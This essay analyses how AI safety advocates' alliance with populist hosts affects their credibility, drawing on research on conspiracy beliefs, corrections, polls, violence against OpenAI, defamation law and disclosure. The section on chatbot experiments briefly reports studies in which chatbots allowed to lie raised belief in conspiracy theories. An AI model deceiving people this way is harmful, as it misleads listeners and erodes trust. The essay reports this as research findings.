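The stories can also hurt advocates if listeners believe them and give up. In 2014 Daniel Jolley and Karen Douglas reported two experiments with fewer than 400 people in total. In the first, people who read arguments for conspiracy theories, such as those about the death of Princess Diana, were less willing to take part in politics than people who read arguments against them, apparently because they felt more powerless. In the second, people who read that climate change was a hoax were less willing to cut their own carbon emissions, partly because they had become less certain about the problem and more disillusioned with climate scientists.

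Sander van der Linden ran a 2015 experiment with 316 Americans. Those who watched a short conspiratorial video about global warming were less likely to sign a petition to reduce it.

The climate results are a poor guide to stories about AI companies, because the climate stories denied the problem the petition was about. A listener who thinks OpenAI murders its critics has an extra reason to want it regulated. The finding about powerlessness is more relevant, since voters could do nothing about a globalist plot that controlled every government. But Bannon constantly tells his audience to act, and in 2025 he used *War Room* to campaign against the proposed ban on state AI laws. No experiment has tested how people respond when a story of secret power comes with a request to call a senator.

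In 2016, Michael Wood found no sign that the label "conspiracy theory" by itself makes a claim less believable, though opponents may expect it to. He gave 150 people a list of historical and speculative claims, and they thought the claims just as likely under the heading "conspiracy theories" as under "ideas". In a second experiment, 802 people read a news article about an invented political scandal, and calling the allegations a conspiracy theory didn't make them less believable. Wood had expected an effect, and suggested that it was missing because films and television have given conspiracy theories a romantic image, or because people now use the term for any talk of corruption.

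However, Wood measured belief in the claims, and a speaker's reputation may suffer even when belief in the claims doesn't fall. Ricky Green and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge a fictional politician who either supported or rejected conspiracy theories. The one who supported them seemed less trustworthy, but also more like an outsider who might change things. That mixture may suit Bannon, but a researcher whose influence depends on people trusting an account of how AI models behave would lose more from it than they gained.

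### Unexpected allies

The best argument for the alliance is that people take advice more seriously when it goes against the speaker's usual side. Chun-Fang Chiang and Brian Knight (2011) found that surprising newspaper endorsements in American presidential elections moved more readers than predictable ones. Readers learn more about a candidate when a left-leaning paper backs a Republican than when it backs a Democrat, because the paper would probably have backed any Democrat. But even the most effective endorsements moved only a few percent of readers.

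Speakers from the listener's own side also have an advantage. Matthew Goldberg and colleagues (2021) ran online climate change ads for a month in two competitive congressional districts, with speakers Republicans might trust, including a former Republican congressman and a retired Air Force general. In a survey of 1,600 residents, Republicans in areas that got the ads were several percentage points more likely to accept that climate change is real, human-caused and harmful.

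Conservatives expect Sanders to ask for regulation, but not Bannon, so Bannon's support for government testing should carry both advantages with them. In these studies, however, the conservative speaker is the one who persuades. If Bannon convinces his listeners that frontier models need testing, the policy gains supporters, but the researcher who gave him the facts may not benefit. The Goldberg team's speakers also kept to one subject, so the research doesn't show how much a host's case for testing is affected when he alleges a murder plot an hour later.

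### What the polls show

If the alliance had made AI safety look like a right-wing cause, Democrats should be turning away from it. Partisan gaps can get very large. In a 2022 Pew survey, 78% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans called climate change a major threat to the country.

In 2025, by contrast, Republicans and Democrats held similar views on AI. In a June Pew survey of about 5,000 adults, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In a Gallup survey that spring, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development.

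Both surveys came before October 2025, when Bannon and Beck signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, so they show opinion before most people could have noticed the alliance. The Future of Life Institute's May 2026 poll suggests that Republican voters were still interested in testing, and Politico's September 2026 poll suggests that most Americans took the risk of extinction seriously. But neither poll can show whether Democrats' trust in safety advocates has changed, and national polls would miss a small shift anyway.

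The Seismic Foundation surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries and found that they ranked extinction lowest among their worries about AI. This doesn't contradict the Politico poll, because someone can think a risk is real and still worry more about losing a job. The Philadelphia Inquirer, which reported the finding, gave no breakdown by party. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) found the same order of concerns in experiments with 10,800 people. Headlines about existential danger increased participants' worry about it, but immediate harms such as bias and misinformation still worried them more.

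Advocates had trouble getting their main message across before they had any populist allies, so Bannon is not to blame for all of it. They also work in a field that people already distrust. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* describes Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys from 2023 to 2025 in which people trusted AI scientists less than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they believed AI scientists' work has dangerous unintended consequences. That belief could help a researcher who warns about those consequences, or hurt one whom the public sees as just another AI scientist.

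### Legislators

Members of Congress have different reasons to care who supports a proposal. In her 2017 book *Strange Bedfellows*, the political scientist Robin Phinney argued that groups gain influence over social policy by working with unlikely partners, because legislators take a varied coalition as a sign that a proposal has broad support. Geoffrey Lorenz (2020) found that congressional committees were more likely to take up bills backed by a wide range of interests. A coalition's size and its campaign contributions made much less difference.

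Bannon's signature on a letter is a sign to a Republican senator that *War Room* won't attack anyone who votes for testing. Bannon can offer that assurance whether or not the senator believes his stories. Associating with him therefore probably helps an advocate more in Republican offices than anywhere else, at least while populists have influence with the president.

Democratic offices may react differently. Amy Kremer, who joined Humans First as its director of conservative coalitions, helped organise the rally in Washington on January 6, 2021, that came before the attack on the Capitol, although she didn't enter the building. Spitfire News, citing the Associated Press, reports this in a critical article on the group. A Democratic legislator could easily find her involvement a stronger reason to keep away than anything Carlson has said about OpenAI. Spitfire News also objects that the Trump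 administration, or governors such as Ron DeSantis of Florida, would enforce many of the laws that the group's left-wing members want, and that those members would have little say in how.

There are no surveys of legislators or their staff on this question. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI & Digital Policy blamed policymakers' split over AI safety on the large sums of money going to the opposing camps, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. She didn't mention who advocates associate with.

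### Scientific peers

Scientists can lose standing because of whom they have worked with, at least when the offence is scientific. Katrin Hussinger and Maikel Pellens (2019) found that when someone was found guilty of misconduct, past collaborators who had no part in it received 8 to 9% fewer citations afterwards than similar researchers. This is probably because readers can't check every result and use a colleague's reputation as a shortcut.

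Appearing on *War Room* gives nobody a reason to doubt a guest's data, because the guest hasn't written a paper with Bannon. Media appearances don't seem to hurt scientists' careers either. Pablo Jensen and colleagues (2008) studied thousands of researchers in France and found that those who spoke to the public did better than average academically, though this may be because confident and productive people do more research and more public speaking.

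Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who are among the best-known computer scientists, signed the same October 2025 statement as Bannon and Beck, with no visible harm to their standing. But they already had prizes and decades of cited work, and a doctoral student who needs a job has much less protection.

Peers' reactions must also depend on whether they find the warning itself reasonable. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Most experts also think claims of imminent danger have no scientific support, which is compatible with the survey because it didn't ask only about the near future. An advocate who says the risk deserves study is well within mainstream opinion in the field, but repeating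 the murder claim would put them outside it and give colleagues who were already sceptical an easy reason to stop listening.

### How opponents have used the alliance

There is no known case of an opponent discrediting a safety advocate by citing an ally's claims about Balaji or a globalist plot. Critics have instead attacked who is behind the advocates. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an article in a partisan newsletter, calls Humans First a "censorship vehicle" that left-wing effective altruists built to infiltrate the right. It names Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal as the people who incorporated the group in California. The article portrays Bannon and Beck as respectable conservatives whom the advocates have fooled, so their presence makes the advocates look devious rather than credulous. Critics of Jacob Coxon similarly attacked his funding and his publicity firm.

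One likely reason is that right-wing critics of AI safety can't use the murder story without hurting their own side. Elon Musk, who called Coxon's warning a "psy op", had posted that Balaji was murdered. Many conservative readers also like Carlson, so a writer who wants to turn them against safety advocates is better off presenting Carlson as a victim.

Left-wing critics don't have that problem, but they have objected to other things. Spitfire News mentions Allen's vote for Trump, a slur he used on X and Bannon's time in jail, but not Balaji. More than fifty people, most of them apparently liberals, still came to the group's town hall in Manhattan. Alexander McCoy, who runs its outreach to the left, told them he had made "weird bedfellows". The alliance is also new, and an AI company facing a close vote in Congress would have a strong incentive to put an advocate's photograph next to Carlson's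 claims.

### Violence and blame

Threats and attacks against AI companies have done advocates more visible harm than their allies' conspiracy stories. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) reports that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in November 2025 after callers told police that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI, had threatened to buy powerful weapons and kill employees.

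On April 10, 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. It set fire to a gate and injured nobody. About an hour and a half later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly struck the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) alleges he had come to kill Altman. He also faces a state charge of attempted murder and has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer said in July that he had been in acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

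The court papers suggest that fear of extinction motivated the attack. In the federal *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Alexis Villalobos (2026) describes a three-part document that police found on Moreno-Gama. One part listed names and addresses of AI executives and investors, another discussed "our impending extinction", and the last was a letter to Altman. The agent's summary does not mention Balaji, globalists or a secret elite, though the full document might, because the agent included only enough to justify an arrest. Prosecutors have not publicly linked the attack to populist hosts' stories.

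The motives in other incidents are less clear or have little to do with AI risk. Two days after the attack, police arrested two people over a gunshot near Altman's home. Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether Altman was the target, and police had released both suspects by the time Gizmodo published *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire*. Somebody also shot at an Indianapolis councillor's home in a dispute over a data center, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In December, South Korean police raided the home of a man who had told Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that he would blow up the company's headquarters. Digital Journal's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) reports that he was apparently joking after the chatbot's answers frustrated him.

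A future attacker could still draw on the conspiracy stories. A listener who is certain that OpenAI kills its critics has a grievance against the company as well as a fear of it. When Roland Imhoff and colleagues (2021) asked people in Germany and the United States to imagine that hidden powers ran their society, participants said they would be less inclined to use lawful politics and more inclined to use illegal or violent means, though imagining an attitude is far from acting on it.

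Safety advocates were blamed almost immediately after the April attack. White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said "doomers" had helped incite it, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports, and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed their rhetoric. In Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a longtime critic of the movement, said apocalyptic talk can radicalise "young, anxious followers" even when nobody calls for violence.

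Some facts supported these critics. A Substack account in Moreno-Gama's name had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that he had also posted 34 messages on the Discord server of PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of advanced AI. KRDO reports that he had talked with the hosts of an AI podcast about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to the man accused of killing a health insurance executive. PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute condemned the attack.

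Weiss-Blatt's argument is psychologically plausible. If someone sincerely believes that a few named people are about to kill everyone, violence can start to look like self-defence, and advocates who give a near date for extinction should take that seriously. But the argument doesn't show that the warning is false, and it would apply just as much to the companies. *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, in Platformer, notes that Altman himself wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

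Nobody has published a poll on whether the attack lowered trust in safety advocates. The radical-flank experiments suggest that such attacks need not do so, as long as the public can tell peaceful campaigners from violent ones. Lehane makes that distinction harder to see. According to Gizmodo, he divides people into those who think AI is the greatest thing ever and "doomers", a category that would include both a research institute that publishes safety tests and an attacker with a petrol bomb.

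## How can advocates raise real concerns without endorsing unfounded ones?

Advocates who appear on populist shows should expect a host to claim eventually that OpenAI had Suchir Balaji killed. The best response is usually to correct the claim immediately with a fact or two, then raise a documented concern about OpenAI. Research on correction supports this approach, although nobody seems to have tested it with talk-show guests who want to be invited back.

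### Five possible responses

Joan Donovan and danah boyd, who study media manipulation, have urged journalists to consider "strategic silence", because denying a rumour can spread it to people who had never heard it. That is good advice for a claim with few followers, but an advocate who is a guest on a show can't keep a claim from an audience that has just heard it from the host. The risk of spreading rumours by denying them may also be exaggerated. In *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023) gave people corrections of false claims they had not seen before. The corrections didn't make them rely on the claims more, either immediately or a week later, though there were mixed signs of such an effect among people who were sceptical of the correction.

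Such stories also don't reliably die out by themselves. After a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, Kirk's allies expected the conspiracy theories about his death to fade. Nearly a year later, the theories had evolved instead, according to Deseret News' *The Alternate Reality of Charlie Kirk's Assassination* (2026). Putterman (2026) noted in *Charlie Kirk’s assassination, one year later* that many of the people spreading them shared Kirk's politics.

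A guest can also change the subject. The linguist George Lakoff has long argued that denying a claim in an opponent's words reinforces it, and that people should talk about their own issue instead. Mary Inman, the whistleblower lawyer, did something similar when Roca News asked whether Balaji had died by suicide. She said she didn't know enough of the facts, expressed sympathy for his family, and described how companies ruin whistleblowers without violence. She said some of her clients with doctorates had become dog walkers. Her answer was honest because she hadn't studied the case, but an advocate who has read the medical examiner's report knows more, and listeners may assume that a guest who simply moves on agrees with the host.

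Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch make the best case for answering at once. In six experiments published in 2019, 1,773 participants followed a discussion in which someone denied established science, for example about vaccines. The denier did the most damage when nobody replied. Either giving the facts or pointing out the denier's misleading technique reduced the damage. On a talk show, though, a correction can take over the interview, as it did when Carlson raised the murder claim with Altman.

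An advocate who is unsure of the facts can correct the claim later. Nadia Brashier and colleagues (2021) showed 2,683 people true and false headlines, some with labels marking them true or false. When people were tested a week later, labels shown after a headline had cut their mistakes by about 25%, compared with 9% for labels shown alongside it and 6% for labels shown beforehand. But the later labels came only seconds after the headline, so the result is stronger evidence for correcting a claim as soon as the host finishes than for waiting until next week. A written correction has room for sources, but many people who heard the claim won't see it unless the show links to it.

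The last option is to stop cooperating with the host. Deborah Lipstadt, a historian of Holocaust denial, refuses to debate deniers because sharing a platform would make their position look like one side of a legitimate dispute. Her argument applies well to a host who says a Jewish cabal controls AI, but less well to Balaji's death, where a reasonable person can want a fuller investigation. Leaving also means losing the audience, so it makes most sense when a host edits out a guest's corrections or keeps accusing a named person after hearing the evidence.

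### How well corrections work

Researchers agree that corrections help, but their estimates vary widely. *Debunking*, a 2017 meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) by Sally Chan and colleagues, covered 6,878 people. Corrections lowered belief in false claims by more than a standard deviation, though much of the false belief remained. They worked less well on people who had come up with their own reasons to support the claim, so they may also work less well on listeners who have spent months looking for clues.

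In 2023 Chan and Dolores Albarracín reported that attempts to debunk false claims about science were, on average, unsuccessful. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) objected in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that this result came from averaging two different measures, how much a correction lowers belief and how much of the false story's effect remains afterward. Suppose a false story raises belief from 20 to 60 on a 100-point scale, and a correction lowers it to 40. The correction removed 20 points of the story's effect and left 20. Chan and Albarracín had counted the remaining effect as a negative, so this case would average to zero even though the correction undid half the damage. Chan and Albarracín (2025) defended their method but said they had never claimed that corrections do nothing. They estimated the drop alone at 0.39 standard deviations, a modest effect.

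Political claims are harder to correct than health claims, particularly among well-educated partisans, according to PsyPost's report on a meta-analysis of 65 studies. Dolan (2026) reports in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* that fact-checking and offering another explanation modestly reduce belief in conspiracy theories.

A correction's content seems to matter more than its style. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes that corrections work best when they explain in detail why a claim is wrong, and that polite corrections work no better than rude ones. Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021) found in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* that it also matters little whether the false claim or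 the fact comes first.

A correction can be more persuasive when it comes from the listener's own side. Adam Berinsky (2017) tested this with the rumour that Barack Obama's health reform would create "death panels" to decide which patients deserved care. A denial from a Republican politician persuaded more people than denials from other sources, presumably because a Republican had nothing to gain by defending the law. But an outsider's correction can also work. *Partisan Fact-Checkers’ Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals’ Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025) reports that openly partisan fact-checkers lowered belief in false claims without causing a backlash. If Joe Allen told *War Room* listeners that the evidence points to suicide, he would probably persuade more of them than a Berkeley researcher would, but the researcher's correction would still be worth making.

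### Experiments with chatbots

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Some then discussed the theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to talk them out of it, while the rest discussed an unrelated topic with the chatbot. The conversations lasted about eight minutes. In the first of two experiments, 27% of the people who discussed their theory ended up doubting it more than believing it, compared with 2% of the others. The effect had not faded two months later.

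In 2026, the journal Science warned readers that Costello and colleagues had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that the paper's public dataset contained stray rows, as Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The researchers released corrected data that September. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190 and still show that belief fell by about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have also reproduced the result in two experiments of their own, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

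Follow-up experiments have mostly confirmed that the evidence is what changes people's minds. Esther Boissin and colleagues found in 2025 that the conversations with AI also work when people think they are talking to a human expert. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* reports a lasting fall in the kind of beliefs that often lie behind talk of globalists. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) tried the method on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud. The most convinced participants changed their views the most, and tailoring the arguments to people's values worked no better than tailoring them to the facts in dispute.

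In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed one feature of the chatbot conversations at a time. Belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale in the ordinary version, but by only 3.8 when the chatbot could not use facts or reasoned arguments. Neither presenting the exchange as a debate nor roughly halving the length of the answers made a detectable difference, although the experiment could have missed moderate ones.

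*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) describes similar experiments run within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the killing of Kirk. The conversations still reduced belief, and did so more than a written list of known facts. The table shows how much further belief fell after each treatment than after a chat about something unrelated. The 2024 figures are from before the correction.

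| Experiment | Treatment | Extra fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 paper, first experiment | Conversation | 16.8 |
| 2024 paper, second experiment | Conversation | 12.3 |
| *Just the Facts*, second experiment | Conversation | 13.1 |
| *Just the Facts*, second experiment | One tailored message | 10.3 |
| After the attempt on Trump | Conversation | 7.0 |
| After the killing of Kirk | Conversation | 7.5 |

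A radio guest can't do all this, because even the shortened conversations contained nearly 600 words from the chatbot, which would take about four minutes to say without interruption, and they answered each person's own reasons. A written page that addresses the wig, the wires and the blood in turn is closer to the tailored message, so an advocate who corrects the claim on air should have one ready to share.

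In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots with permission to lie could raise belief in conspiracy theories about as well as they could lower it. A later correction undid the effect, which suggests that even an hour-long interview like Carlson's with Balaji's mother is worth answering.

### What defamation law allows

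Advocates also have a legal reason to be careful with the murder claim. To win a defamation case in the United States, a person generally has to show that someone made a false and damaging statement of fact about them to others, and that the speaker was at fault. An accusation of murder is so plainly damaging that many states let a jury presume the harm.

How much fault a person suing for defamation must prove depends on who they are. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court required public officials to prove "actual malice", and it later extended the rule to public figures. Actual malice means that the speaker knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it when making it, whether or not they acted out of spite. A careless speaker who sincerely believes a false story will therefore usually win. As a public figure, Altman would have to meet this standard.

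Private people who sue for defamation usually have to prove only negligence, meaning that a reasonably careful speaker would have caught the mistake. The Court allowed states to set that lower standard in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), after a John Birch Society magazine falsely tied a Chicago lawyer to a communist plot against the police. The friends who travelled with Balaji and the manager of his building are probably private people, so accusing one of them would be legally riskier than accusing Altman. Companies can sue too, so saying "OpenAI killed Suchir Balaji" is riskier than saying "AI companies kill whistleblowers," which doesn't identify a particular company.

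Phrasing an accusation as a question protects a speaker only if listeners would take it as a real question. In *Chapin v. Knight-Ridder* (1993), a federal appeals court gave wide latitude to genuine questions but accepted that a question can be defamatory if a reasonable person would hear it as a false statement of fact. Presenting the accusation as an opinion doesn't automatically protect the speaker, because an opinion can imply false facts. People who repeat an accusation are generally as liable as the person who first made it, so attributing it to someone else, as in "his mother says," offers less protection than it seems to.

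A host's reputation can help defend against a lawsuit, however. In 2020 a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit against Fox News by the former model Karen McDougal, whom Carlson had accused of extorting Trump. The judge ruled, among other things, that reasonable viewers would take his words as exaggerated commentary. A researcher whose audience expects precision couldn't rely on that defence.

The Sandy Hook judgments against Alex Jones show how costly false accusations can become. Relatives of the dead testified that his followers had sent them death and rape threats. Jones still owes $1.25 billion in a Connecticut case, according to ABC News' *What to know about Alex Jones' Texas court win* (2026), though the families had collected nothing by August 2026. *Court cuts $50M judgment against Infowars' Alex Jones* (Vertuno, 2026) reports that a Texas court cut a separate award that month from nearly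 $50 million to about $6 million, mainly because state law limited punitive damages to $750,000 per plaintiff.

But these cases are a poor guide to what would happen to someone who accused Altman. Judges in both states found Jones liable by default because he had failed to hand over evidence, so the juries decided only how much he owed, not whether he had merely been asking questions. His victims were also grieving private citizens, and he had repeated the claim for years. A public figure suing over one remark would find it much harder to win. A guest who sits silently while a host makes the accusation risks their reputation, but normally not a lawsuit.

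### A reply to "AI companies kill whistleblowers"

Suppose a host says that AI companies kill whistleblowers and turns to the guest for a comment. The guest could answer:

> San Francisco's medical examiner found that Suchir Balaji died by suicide, and nobody has shown that an AI company was involved. His parents don't accept that finding. They lost their son, and I understand why they want every question answered. We do know that OpenAI told people leaving the company they could lose shares they'd already earned if they criticised it, and it backed down only after a reporter found out. Senator Grassley's bill to protect people at AI companies who report dangers has never had a vote, and it should get one.

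This takes about 40 seconds to say. The opening sentence gives the official finding and then addresses the charge against the companies separately, so that a listener who doubts the finding can still accept that there is no evidence for the charge. "Nobody has shown" is more accurate than "it's impossible", since new evidence could still turn up. If there is time, the guest should add that the apartment was locked and that its records showed no one else entering, because the chatbot experiments suggest that such details persuade people better than an appeal to authority.

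The guest mentions the parents' disagreement because much of the audience already knows about it and would notice if they left it out. The guest then offers sympathy without agreeing that somebody killed their son. In the experiments after the assassination attempt on Trump and the killing of Kirk, the chatbot sometimes argued that unfounded theories disrespect victims and their families. That argument would be cruel here, because Balaji's parents believe the theory.

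The sentence about shares gives listeners a true example of a powerful company putting pressure on its critics, which is what worries them. The guest also says that OpenAI backed down, because otherwise the practice would sound current. Naming Grassley, a Republican, shows a conservative audience that the bill comes from someone on their side. Balaji's mother also wants stronger protection for whistleblowers, so the guest can turn to that subject without disregarding her.

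The final sentence gives listeners something to ask for, which may help counter the feeling of powerlessness that conspiracy stories can produce. It will need updating if the bill advances or lapses.

A host may press the guest on whether they really trust the police. The guest can admit that the city performed only a partial autopsy and say that independent pathologists should review the photographs from the second autopsy. But an incomplete investigation isn't the same as a cover-up, and reporters checked some of the building's records themselves. After that, it is better to return to the bill than to argue about the wig.

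### Disclosing money and publicity help

Advocates who demand openness from AI companies should expect questions about their own backers. The story about Jacob Coxon's publicity firm would have been much smaller if he had announced the firm's help himself. Kipling Williams and colleagues found in 1993 that mock jurors judged a defendant less harshly when his own lawyer revealed a damaging fact before the prosecution did. Advocates who admit they want to persuade people may not be much less persuasive, either. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues told some participants beforehand that the chatbot would try to change their minds. Their belief fell by 9.1 points, which was not detectably less than the 10.9-point drop in the ordinary version.

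Besides listing its donors, a group should say whether its main funders own shares in an AI company, who arranges its interviews and who pays for its travel. It should publish and date this disclosure before a campaign starts, so that nobody can accuse it of admitting these ties only when caught. A nonprofit in Redwood Research's position could state its indirect tie to Anthropic at the top of any report on OpenAI. A guest on a talk show could say the same in one sentence.

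Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore found in a 2005 experiment that advisers who disclosed a conflict gave more biased advice than those who didn't, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. A group that criticises its funders' competitors should therefore also ask someone who doesn't share its funding to check its work. When donors have good reason to stay anonymous, such as fear of harassment, the group can still publish what share of its budget comes from anonymous gifts and whether any of those donors has money in an AI company.
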